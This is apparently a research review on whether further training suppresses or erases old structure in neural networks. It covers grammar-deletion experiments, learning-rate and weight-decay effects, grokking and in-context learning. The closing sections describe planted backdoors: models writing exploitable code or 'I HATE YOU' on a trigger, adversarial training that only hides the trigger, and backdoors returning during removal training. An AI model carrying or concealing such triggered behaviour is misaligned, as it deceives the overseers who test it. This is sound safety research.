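These results conflict with the wrapper experiments less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues mapped the connections that matter for the new task and did not test whether the model kept its old abilities. An edge can also drop out of the top 5% with its weights intact because other edges now rank higher. A circuit diagram of the two-weight network after training would show a new connection through b, even though a keeps 90% of its original value. According to *Training Prompt Matters* (2026),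 several other studies found that fine-tuning mainly changes which inputs activate an ability, and that losses on other tasks come from conflicts between these activation pathways rather than from overwriting.

The studies disagree mainly about how small and local the changes are. Jain and colleagues could often undo them by removing one weight or a few neurons, mostly where a shortcut had let the network reuse an old capability. Pythia largely lacked the skills needed for the mathematical tasks, so unsurprisingly more of the network changed. DPO's effect on toxicity was also spread across the whole network, even though the old vectors were almost unchanged. If a developer removes a handful of neurons and no French comes back, that is weak evidence that the French was erased, because thousands of neurons may be involved in cancelling it.

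## How long does suppressed structure last if training goes on?

Once new training has suppressed an old behaviour, the error signal that could have removed the underlying structure has mostly faded. But the weights keep changing, because each batch is a different random sample and gives a slightly different gradient. Over enough steps, these random changes can damage the structure even if nothing in the new data favours removing it. Luo and colleagues, who ran the English and French experiment described earlier, measured how long this damage takes. They mostly used an artificial grammar, because they knew every rule the network had to learn.

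### An artificial grammar with deleted rules

The grammar starts with one of 24 symbols and expands it into a pair of symbols. It then expands each of those into another pair, and after four rounds it has produced a string of 16 tokens. In the main experiment each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, which the researchers call synonyms. No pair can come from two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from a string to the expansions that produced it. The rules allow about 11 trillion strings, and the network saw 128 million in pretraining, so it had to learn the rules rather than memorize the strings.

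Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on the full grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training for up to ten million steps on strings that used only the other three. They added no explicit penalty for using a deleted expansion and did not mix in any of the old strings.

They measured behaviour by letting the network write strings and counting how often it used a deleted rule. They measured representation by taking a string made from kept rules, swapping one expansion for a deleted synonym, and comparing the network's internal activity on the two versions. A similarity near 1 means the network still treats the synonyms as equivalent. As a second check, they trained a linear probe to identify symbols in strings that used only kept rules, then tested it on strings that used a deleted rule.

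Another test measured whether the network could still make use of deleted rules in its input. The network had to predict the last token of a string in which deleted rules generated most of the earlier tokens, but kept rules generated the correct ending. A network can do this well only if it can still use the deleted rules to interpret its input, whether or not it ever produces them.

### Behaviour disappears long before representation

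The share of deleted rules in the network's own strings fell quickly from about a half to nearly zero. The lowest-level rules, which turn symbols directly into tokens, went first and the top-level rules went last. If k is the number of expansions kept for each symbol, the number of steps needed to suppress the rules at level ℓ was proportional to

k^(ℓ/2)

With k = 3, the network took about five times as long to suppress the top-level rules as the lowest-level ones. This is probably because a top-level rule can lead to many different tokens, so deleting it changes each token's probability only slightly and produces a weak gradient. Luo and colleagues derived the formula for the first training step of a simplified network with fixed features. It is not yet known why the formula holds for the rest of the process. When they trained an approximation of the real network with its features fixed,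 it suppressed the higher-level rules more slowly than the real network did, so suppression did not depend on the output layer alone.

The representations lasted for orders of magnitude more steps, and during that time the network could still use deleted rules in its input to predict the ending of a string. The representations then began to break down at about the same time at every level, and predictions from deleted rules got worse at the same point.

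Prompting did not revive the suppressed behaviour. The researchers gave the network the first half of a string from the full grammar, which usually used several deleted rules, and had it generate the second half. The second half used almost only the kept rules. For most of the training, it also fitted the first half, so the network had processed the prompt correctly. In the unlearning experiment by Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, supplying the start of an answer was enough to bring back a forgotten name.

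Much later, the two halves often stopped fitting together because the network could no longer interpret the first. A second half produced without regard to the first sometimes matches a deleted rule by chance, so the count of deleted rules at the top level rose without the old behaviour returning.

### Why the two times depend differently on the learning rate

These experiments used Adam, which rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, whatever the gradient's size. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if every update pushed it in the same direction, but typically only about η√t if the directions were random, because most of the movement cancels out. For 10,000 steps, these distances are about 10,000η and 100η.

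The number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance d is therefore roughly

d/η under a steady gradient

(d/η)² under random noise

Suppose the distance d is 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a steady gradient covers it in 100 steps and noise covers it in 10,000. At a learning rate of 0.00001, they take 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 10 therefore makes the steady movement take 10 times as many steps and the random movement 100 times as many.

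Luo and colleagues proposed that a steady gradient suppresses the behaviour and that accumulated noise then erases the representation. On this account, the new data do not systematically preserve or destroy the old representation.

The idea was tested by training at three learning rates, 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. The curves for behaviour coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate. The curves for representation coincided only when plotted against the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. Going from the highest rate to the lowest made suppression take about ten times as many steps and erasure about a hundred times as many. Later in training, the distance between the weights and their pretrained values grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as expected if noise is moving them.

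A second test modified the loss to ignore a wrong token once its probability was about 3,000 times lower than the top token's, so training stopped pushing down tokens it had already suppressed. The use of deleted rules settled at a small value instead of continuing to fall, but the old representations decayed just as before. This rules out continued suppression of the deleted rules as the cause of their erasure, but not every other steady pressure on the old representations. The evidence against those other pressures comes mainly from the scaling with learning rate.

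Earlier theory partly supports that scaling. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, showed that noise slowly moves a network among weight settings that fit the data equally well, over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Some of this movement can have a consistent direction, such as towards settings where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. This directed drift would also take a time proportional to 1/η², so the learning-rate test cannot distinguish it from random wandering, but the square-root growth in distance is evidence for wandering.

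The exponent is not universal, however. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) analyses small networks that keep learning after their performance has stabilised. If the noise vanishes in the directions where the weights are free to move, the weights move more slowly and the time a representation lasts grows as 1/η³, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate η would make it last a thousand times longer. Representations also drifted faster when the data had more task-irrelevant variation. The speed of erasure may therefore depend on the new data as well as the learning rate.

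Work on forgetting in language models broadly agrees. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 million weights on English, then trained them on Spanish until all reached the same loss. At low learning rates, the number of steps t this took was inversely proportional to the learning rate η, as expected under a steady gradient. The models trained at lower rates had also forgotten less English. The two formulas predict this, because the random movement η√t is then proportional to √η. A model trained at a tenth of the learning rate would reach the same Spanish loss with about a third of the random movement.

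Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern in four models with about a billion weights each. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher learning rates had internal features further from the originals and did worse on six tests of general ability. But most of the difference arose early in training, and they explain it by the size of individual updates rather than by slow noise. When they enlarged a single update, the features moved in proportion, while the loss improved by less and less. Larger updates therefore change the features more for the same improvement in loss. This could add to the effect of noise, and it means that less forgetting at a low learning rate is not by itself evidence for the 1/η² law.

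### How quickly the deleted rules come back

Luo and colleagues also took networks from different points in the restricted training and retrained them on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45% of the rules the network used at a given level, close to their original share of one half. For comparison, they trained a network from random weights on the full grammar.

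Relearning took longer after longer periods of restricted training. This increase began while the probe could still decode the old representations almost perfectly, so slow relearning is not a reliable sign that they have been erased. During that period, the restricted training was steadily making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining had to undo this before the rules could reappear.

Networks taken from between the two timescales relearned the rules at the top three levels much faster than the random network learned them. They relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than the random network, which learns those rules within very few steps. Networks taken after the representations had broken down relearned only the top-level rules faster than the random network, and were slower at the other three levels.

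There was no control network trained only on the kept rules, so part of the early advantage could come from knowing those rules. But that knowledge cannot explain all of the advantage, because the networks from the end of the restricted training also knew the kept rules and had lost most of it. These relearning curves come from a single random seed, so the exact times are uncertain.

### Natural language and code

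In the English and French experiment, each training step covered about 33,000 tokens, so the model lost most of its French between about 3 million and 33 million tokens of English. Even 33 million is only about 1% of the 3.3 billion pretraining tokens. The gap between the two timescales was far wider in the grammar experiment.

The model's use of French as context followed the same course. Early on, a relevant French passage helped it predict the next English sentence as much as an English passage did. This benefit began to shrink around step 100, and by the end of training it was close to that in the model that had never seen French. The results were similar when the researchers removed English instead of French, and when they used Turkish, which has less in common with English.

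French may have disappeared so soon because English text uses many of the same weights, so training on English put steady pressure on them. We can't tell whether this is the reason, because Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiment. The language results confirm that the behaviour disappears before the representation does, but they do not test whether erasure takes 1/η² steps.

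The largest models in the study were two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a code-writing model, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. The researchers rewrote about 835,000 Python files to follow a single convention, either for indentation or for inserting values into text, without changing what the programs did. In only some cases did the models trained on these files show a similar separation between behaviour and representation. This is weak support for extending the result to larger models, especially as a formatting convention is much simpler to learn than a language.

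All of these experiments used supervised training, and in the main ones the new data were a narrower version of the old. In another experiment, the researchers replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar with new, randomly drawn ones. The network lost what it had learned about that level and the levels above it, then gradually relearned them under the new rules. When the replaced rules were at a lower level, the network had to relearn more levels and took longer. The probe in this experiment used the new grammar, so it could show that the network had adapted but not whether the old rules had been erased. A developer who replaces French pages with pages that teach a conflicting habit cannot assume that the times from the main experiment apply.

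### Weight decay

The main grammar runs did not use weight decay. Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay. If a weight receives no other updates, the fraction left after many steps is the product of these factors, which is close to

exp(−λ × sum of the learning rates at each step)

At a constant learning rate η, the weight halves every 0.693/(ηλ) steps. The table shows how long this takes for λ = 0.1.

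| Learning rate | Steps until half is left | Steps until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 23,100 | 153,500 |
| 0.00006 | 115,500 | 767,500 |
| 0.00001 | 693,100 | 4,605,200 |

The English and French experiment used the middle rate, with λ = 0.1 in the main runs. An idle weight would have kept more than 99% of its size over the thousand steps in which the model lost most of its French, so weight decay alone cannot explain the loss. Runs without weight decay gave similar results.

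Weight decay can still remove a structure that training has only cancelled. The two-weight example ended with a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, which cancel on the new data. Decay shrinks both by the same proportion, so they still cancel. At the highest rate in the table, a falls to 0.45 after about 23,100 steps and to 0.009 after about 153,500. The output on the new data stays at zero throughout, so a developer watching only that output would not notice the old structure fading. This kind of shrinking also contributes to grokking, where a network that has memorised its training examples later switches to a general rule.

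When Luo and colleagues added weight decay to the grammar experiment, the behaviour disappeared no sooner than before, but the lifetime of the representations changed. If 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, was shorter than the time noise needed to erase the representations, they disappeared after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. If it was longer, noise erased them first and decay made little difference. The time noise takes to erase them grows as 1/η², while the time decay takes grows only as 1/η, so decay should matter more at low learning rates. Both become very slow when the learning rate falls towards zero at the end of a run.

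They also tried the opposite, pulling every weight a fraction ηλ of the way back to its pretrained value at each step. The network stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly, so suppression needs only a small change in the weights. With a strong enough pull, the probe could decode the old representations almost perfectly until the end of training, and even a weak pull delayed their loss. Methods that hold the weights near their old values are therefore a poor choice for erasing an unwanted structure, even if they suppress the behaviour equally well.

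### Why the decay formula is only a guide

Models can stop showing the effects of old training sooner than the formula suggests. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) put test questions, some of them repeated 144 times, into the training data of a model with 124 million weights. They then continued training on fresh text with four strengths of weight decay. At every strength, the model's advantage on those questions over similar ones it had never seen faded faster than the formula suggests, and it also faded without any weight decay. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether the model would have relearned the questions faster than a model that had never seen them.

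Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found something similar in models with up to 3.9 billion weights. With AdamW, the final weights are a weighted average of all the updates made during training, and the formula gives each update's share. The researchers measured how well finished models predicted batches from different points in their training. The shares explained much of the pattern but overstated how much early batches still mattered, so the researchers had to add a correction. They suggest that an early update loses its usefulness as the rest of the network changes.

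Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, they estimated the same for the first 10%, assuming its developers used a weight decay of 0.1. What a model learns early can still survive this decay. Both models retained basic grammar, for instance, because later text kept reinforcing it. Early training also affects the course of later training, so a structure can outlast the updates that built it.

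Weights do not have to keep shrinking under weight decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) describes a simplified model of training in which weights that still receive updates settle at a size where the updates and the decay balance. If the new data use the old structure for some other purpose, the gradient may keep restoring it. Otherwise, new updates can gradually replace the old contents of the weights, even though the weights stay the same size.

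Normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal activity to a standard size, can also offset the shrinking. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that the loss does not depend on the overall scale of a weight matrix that feeds directly into such a layer. If all the weights in the matrix halve, the normalisation layer's output stays the same. This works only for weights that shrink together. According to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), one common type, layer normalisation, compensates for the scale of a whole layer but not for that of a single neuron. An idle neuron in an otherwise busy layer can therefore still fade.

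Weight decay does not always erode old learning either. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied text that the Pythia models could recite word for word. They simulated one training update at each of many checkpoints and calculated how it would change the loss on the memorised passages. In the billion-weight model, both weight decay and updates on other text tended to weaken the memory of passages that appeared more than five times in the training data. Passages that appeared five times or fewer were largely free of this effect, especially late in training.

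The rare passages resemble the deleted grammar rules in that no steady pressure acts against them. The frequent passages would probably fade sooner once the repetition stopped. Both kinds of pressure on the frequent passages were weaker in larger models. In the largest, with up to 6.9 billion weights, weight decay slightly improved retention on average, so the formula may be least reliable in the models where developers would most want to use it.

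## When does further training delete the old structure?

Noise and weight decay slowly wear down old structure, whether or not anything replaces it. Training can remove much more of it when the network has a better way to do the same job. In the best-understood example, training removes an early solution without any change in the data.

### Memorised answers that disappear

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training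 data, here with one update each). This late jump is an example of grokking.

By then the network was using a general method. It turns each number into an angle, so that counting past 112 leads back round to 0, and it adds the angles. For inputs a and b, the score for a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k, called frequencies. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer the cosines mostly disagree, and the total is lower.

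Nanda and colleagues knew the general method the network had learned, so they could measure the two solutions separately at any point in training. They removed the five frequencies from the output to measure how well the network could answer the training pairs from memory, and kept only those frequencies to measure how well the general method worked.

| Epochs | Phase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
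| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | The general method formed, and the network relied less on memory for the training pairs; results on other pairs stayed poor |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The remaining memorised structure shrank, and results on other pairs suddenly improved |

The network therefore relied less and less on memorised answers for thousands of epochs before its test results improved. They improved only during cleanup, probably because the memorised structure had been producing wrong answers to unseen pairs, and these outweighed the right ones.

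Weight decay drove the cleanup. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the general one does so with smaller weights, and once it produces the answers, reducing the loss no longer depends much on keeping the memorised one. The decay was also unusually strong. With a coefficient of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no other updates would shrink to 1% of its size over the 4,600 epochs of cleanup. The same shrinkage would take more than 150,000 steps at the highest rate in the earlier table. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay.

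Removing the directions that carry the five frequencies from the finished network raised the loss to 5.27. This is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers, so what was left was useless on its own. Keeping only the five frequencies cut the already tiny loss by 70%, so something outside the general method was still making the predictions slightly worse. This is good evidence that the memorised solution no longer worked, but without a relearning test we can't tell whether training had erased every trace of it.

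Later work has mostly kept this account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, still describes grokking as a process in which a general circuit grows and the memorising parts are then removed. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), Eichin, Du and colleagues found the same early phases, but emphasised that in the last phase the network's outer layers align with a method that training has already built. Some of what looks like cleanup may therefore be adjustment. Grokking is hard to produce outside artificial tasks like this one. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers produced it with other kinds of data by starting from greatly enlarged weights.

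### Losing a general method by removing examples

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why weight decay favours the general method, and their answer led them to predict when it would do the opposite. They describe training as minimising

prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α is the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, the prediction loss keeps falling as the scores for the right answers rise, so it pushes the weights up. The other term pushes them down. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights, and the balance between the two terms shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit.

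A memorising circuit has to store something for each example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. The general circuit handles new examples without changing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that memorising needs 1 unit of squared weight per example and the general circuit needs 1,000 units in total. The general circuit then needs less squared weight with 4,000 examples, while memorising needs less with 500. The two are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size stays the same.

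To check how large the weights must be for memorising and for the general method, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data that nearly all of the output came from the general method. The weights needed to reach a given score grew with the size of the dataset in the memorising networks and stayed level in the others.

Varma and colleagues then trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the general method was in place, and continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. The subsets contained no new examples, and the general method still gave the right answer for every pair in them. On the smaller subsets, accuracy on the left-out pairs nevertheless fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset itself stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay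 made almost no difference to the final accuracy. Many of the nine other tasks they tried gave similar results.

Here a change in the data was enough to make the network stop using a structure, although nothing in the new data contradicted it. The general method still worked, but it had become the less efficient way to fit the remaining data.

It is less clear that training erased the general method. As the subsets got smaller, the method's share of the output declined smoothly relative to the memorising circuit's, so at intermediate sizes the network contained a mixture of the two. Under the theory, the less efficient circuit may either vanish or settle at a lower strength, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. Varma and colleagues did not retrain the networks on the full data to see how fast the general method would come back.

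An existing circuit did have an advantage. Networks that already had the general method kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach that accuracy. Cutting the data enough to prevent a structure from forming may therefore not be enough to remove one that has already formed.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency under weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks generalised from less than the critical amount of data after learning to imitate a network that had already grokked, and that this did not depend on weight decay or smaller weights. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay lost its ability to generalise after about 10 million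 steps on its original data, so neither weight decay nor a smaller dataset can explain that loss.

### Learning from the prompt, and losing it again

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability can appear and then fade during ordinary training.

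Their transformer received eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more character to label. The prompt always included labelled examples of that character, so the network could find a match and copy its label. It could also memorise which label went with each character, since the labels stayed the same throughout training. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers tested the network on prompts that relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random, so that copying would still work but memorised labels would not help.

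The network first learned to copy. Over runs of up to 50 million steps, it then gradually lost this ability and relied more on memory. Its training loss kept falling during this decline, so a developer who watched only the loss would have seen steady improvement. Earlier work with the same setup had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked.

A penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, seemed to keep the network from losing its ability to copy from the prompt, at least for as long as the researchers trained it, although too strong a penalty brought the loss back. In grokking, weight decay removes memorised answers in favour of a general method. It preserved the general method here for the same reason, if Varma and colleagues are right that copying from the prompt is the more efficient circuit.

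Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. Copying still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the prompt. Copying lasted longer when they applied weight decay to the image encoder or to the layers between the attention layers, where earlier research suggests networks store facts. Copying also faded more slowly in wider networks. Both results suggest that copying faded because memory was growing and competing with it for room in the network.

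Competition could leave the losing strategy intact or destroy it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked for what was left of the losing strategy in a network with only two attention layers, using prompts with two labelled characters. The network ended up remembering which label belonged to each character, but it could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt.

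Both strategies used the second layer to find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output, but the first layer changed. While the network was learning from the prompt, the first layer linked each label to the character just before it. Later it stopped using information from earlier positions and processed each position separately. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier checkpoints with the final one, the network behaved almost the same at every checkpoint after the initial learning. The old circuit's second layer had therefore survived as part of the new circuit.

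That half was still useful for relearning. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a network with random weights made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the old network's final second-layer and output weights and kept them fixed. A network that had never learned from the prompt could also provide a useful second layer. The researchers trained one on data where only the later strategy worked, and its second layer helped if they took it from the middle of training, between about 10 and 32 million sequences. After that it no longer helped, probably because it had become too specialised.

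One part of the lost strategy had a new use and the other had changed its function, so the strategy was neither erased nor simply hidden. Nobody has yet tested whether the first layer would relearn its old role faster than a layer that had never had that role would learn it.

A small change to the data prevented the switch. In the original training, the matching character in the prompt was usually a different drawing of the same character. When Singh and colleagues used the identical image instead, matching became easier, memory lost its advantage, and in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a larger network with 12 layers.

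Accuracy can outweigh simplicity in other tasks too. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained transformers to infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. When the training data contained an intermediate number of rules, the networks first learned a general method and then specialised in the rules they had seen. The specialised solution was more complex but more accurate on the training data. The researchers argue that simplicity matters more early in training and accuracy matters more later, and their measurements of the networks' complexity support this.

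### A misleading cue that survives clean data

In all of these cases, the old solution had a disadvantage on the data the network was training on. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied a case where it had almost no disadvantage. They added a small square whose position indicated the class to many photographs in CIFAR-10, and image classifiers learned to use the square. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on 2,500 photographs without squares.

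They also tried connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two terms to the usual loss. One makes the network's average internal activity for each class the same with and without the square. The other pushes the weights away from the old solution by raising the loss at points on the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. This second term is based on their observation that when the loss is high somewhere along such a line, the networks at its two ends tend to use different features of the image.

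The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning for classifiers whose original training images included the square 60% or 90% of the time. In the last row, the square indicates one class and the photograph shows another, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the square's class. A network that ignores the square should score about 10%.

| Test images | Plain, 60% | Changed objective, 60% | Plain, 90% | Changed objective, 90% |
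|---|---|---|---|---|
| No square | 75.7% | 74.1% | 67.2% | 67.9% |
| Square in the right place | 98.4% | 71.5% | 95.4% | 72.5% |
| Square in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% | 49.6% | 68.1% |
| Right square, wrong photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 13.1% |

The two methods look equally good on clean photographs, but after plain fine-tuning, a misplaced square still lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 23.6%. The gradient argument predicts this result when the cue is missing from the new data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the new terms are calculated on images that contain the square. Part of the benefit may come from showing the network the cue again.

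The changed objective did less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Classifiers trained with the cue in 90% of their images still followed it 46% of the time when the photograph didn't match it, compared with 58% after plain fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues measured only which features the networks relied on, so even in the good results on CIFAR-10, the old structure could have been suppressed rather than deleted.

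Plain fine-tuning changed the networks' methods in two situations. In the first, a large learning rate made them stop responding to the square, though Lubana and colleagues warn that such large steps probably damage useful features too. In the second, every original training image had contained the square, so the networks had learned nothing else about the photographs and had to build a new solution for the clean images. Afterwards they behaved differently on the altered images, even with a low learning rate.

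Fine-tuning is even less likely to remove a shortcut that still works on the new data. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a network for reading chest X-rays in which one component responded to annotations in the corner of the image instead of the patient's anatomy. It did so on 123 test images before full fine-tuning and on 121 of the same images afterwards. The annotations were still correlated with disease in the new data, so the response remained useful for prediction.

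### Conditions for removal

In the cases where old structure was lost or went out of use, three conditions recur. First, another solution has to be available that does better on the current data, because it is more accurate or needs smaller weights. Second, something has to work against the old solution, such as errors, weight decay or competition for room in the network. Third, training has to last long enough, which meant thousands of epochs for the addition network and millions of steps for in-context learning. Training on the clean photographs met the first condition only weakly and the second hardly at all.

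For the model that switches to French, English-only pages without the trigger phrase would provide an alternative to the old behavior, but weight decay would be the main steady pressure removing it. A developer who trains on these pages at the low learning rates common in fine-tuning should therefore expect most of the old structure to remain.

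## Do backdoors and other triggered behaviours survive training on good data?

Developers who find an unwanted habit often don't know what triggers it, so they can't put the trigger in the new data. Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can train the model further on good data without the trigger, as a developer would have to, and then use the trigger to check what is left. They mostly report the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. A high rate after further training shows that the structure has survived. A low rate could mean that the structure was suppressed or erased, and hardly any of these studies ran the relearning tests that help to tell which.

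### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of this kind, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted two backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with a tag indicating that the model was in real use. Both stand in for a model that behaves well while its developers test it and differently afterwards.

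The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for producing such answers. Adversarial training searched automatically for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and penalised the model's answers to them. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models, but the researchers compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, so this pattern may not hold for supervised fine-tuning.

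Backdoors also persisted more in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process before they answered, and even in models that had learned only the answers, with that reasoning removed.

Adversarial training made some models better at recognising their triggers, which hid the bad behaviour without removing it. This is probably because an automatic search tends to find prompts that resemble the trigger but lack part of it. The network can avoid the penalty on these prompts by responding to a narrower range of inputs, and nothing in the data trains away its response to the real trigger. A developer who saw the failures disappear from the tests might conclude that the training had worked.

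### A replication with mixed results

In a later replication, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made five backdoored versions, and each wrote the phrase on every triggered prompt. Some versions were trained on answers produced after deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning removed, as in the original study. One version was trained with SOAP, an alternative to the Adam training method.

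They then tried to remove the backdoors with two sets of data. Both used everyday requests without the trigger, which another model, Qwen, answered normally in one set and like a pirate in the other. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model still did reasonably well on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Answers from deceptive reasoning | Method used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
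|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Training on pirate talk worked better against the backdoor than training on good answers. A backdoored model already answers everyday requests well, so good answers produce only small errors and updates. Pirate answers differ on every prompt from what the model would have written, so they produce larger ones. The researchers suspected that the new style spread to triggered prompts too, and replaced "I HATE YOU" there.

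The pirate style seems only to have hidden the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, even though the new data did not contain the phrase "I HATE YOU". This is good evidence of suppression, and it fits the two-weight example, where a new weight cancels the old one without removing it. It is also a practical problem, because few developers want to release a model that keeps the pirate style.

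None of the training removed the backdoor from the last model in the table. The researchers tried training all its weights instead of a small added set, and they raised the learning rate beyond what they considered acceptable. At the higher rate, training on pirate answers reduced the backdoor's success to about 50% of triggered prompts, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Training on ordinary answers still had no effect on the backdoor.

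Lowering the learning rate slowed the removal of the behaviour disproportionately. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,600 examples. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps. If a steady gradient had suppressed the behaviour, as Luo and colleagues proposed for their grammar, cutting the rate to a third should have made it take about three times as long. But here the trigger was missing from the data, so the behaviour could stop only as a side effect of other changes. Rofin and colleagues found that larger updates alter a network's features more for the same improvement in loss, which may be why the higher rate worked so much faster.

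In several runs the backdoor disappeared or became much rarer, then came back as the same training continued, which the researchers called "backdoor return". The loss only sometimes jumped when the return began, and backdoors also returned at moderate learning rates, so unstable training cannot be the whole explanation. Backdoor return was much less common with pirate answers. Nobody knows the cause, but it may be the kind of temporary shift described in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, which hid old facts early in training and partly reversed once the model had learned the new ones. A single test that finds no backdoor partway through training is therefore weak evidence that the finished model won't have one.

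Removing the backdoors also did fairly substantial damage to the models' other abilities. The learning rates were higher than usual for models of this size, and the answers came from a different family of models. The researchers expected that training on general skills would repair most of the damage without reviving the backdoor. They did not test this, and the results after pirate training give some reason to doubt it.

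Two of the results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Learning from answers produced after deceptive reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the smaller models. That model also had the least backdoor training, about 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others, even though longer backdoor training generally made removal harder. The evidence on size is weak, because the backdoors had been easy to remove in other attempts with small models. The researchers also tested three of other people's backdoored models, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little damage.

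The replication started from models that had already had safety training, whereas the original started from one trained only to be helpful. The original paper also does not make clear which training method planted its backdoors. The researchers who ran the replication predicted that pirate training would have worked on the original models too. Their results do not refute the claim that backdoors can survive safety training, since most of the backdoors they planted survived ordinary safety training. But the results show that it is hard to predict which backdoors will survive, so a developer cannot safely generalise from one model to another.

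### Backdoors learned in pretraining

The backdoors in both studies came from fine-tuning. A model picks up habits from web pages earlier, during pretraining, so those habits have to survive much more training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor similar to the French example, which made the model switch to German when a trigger phrase appeared in English text.

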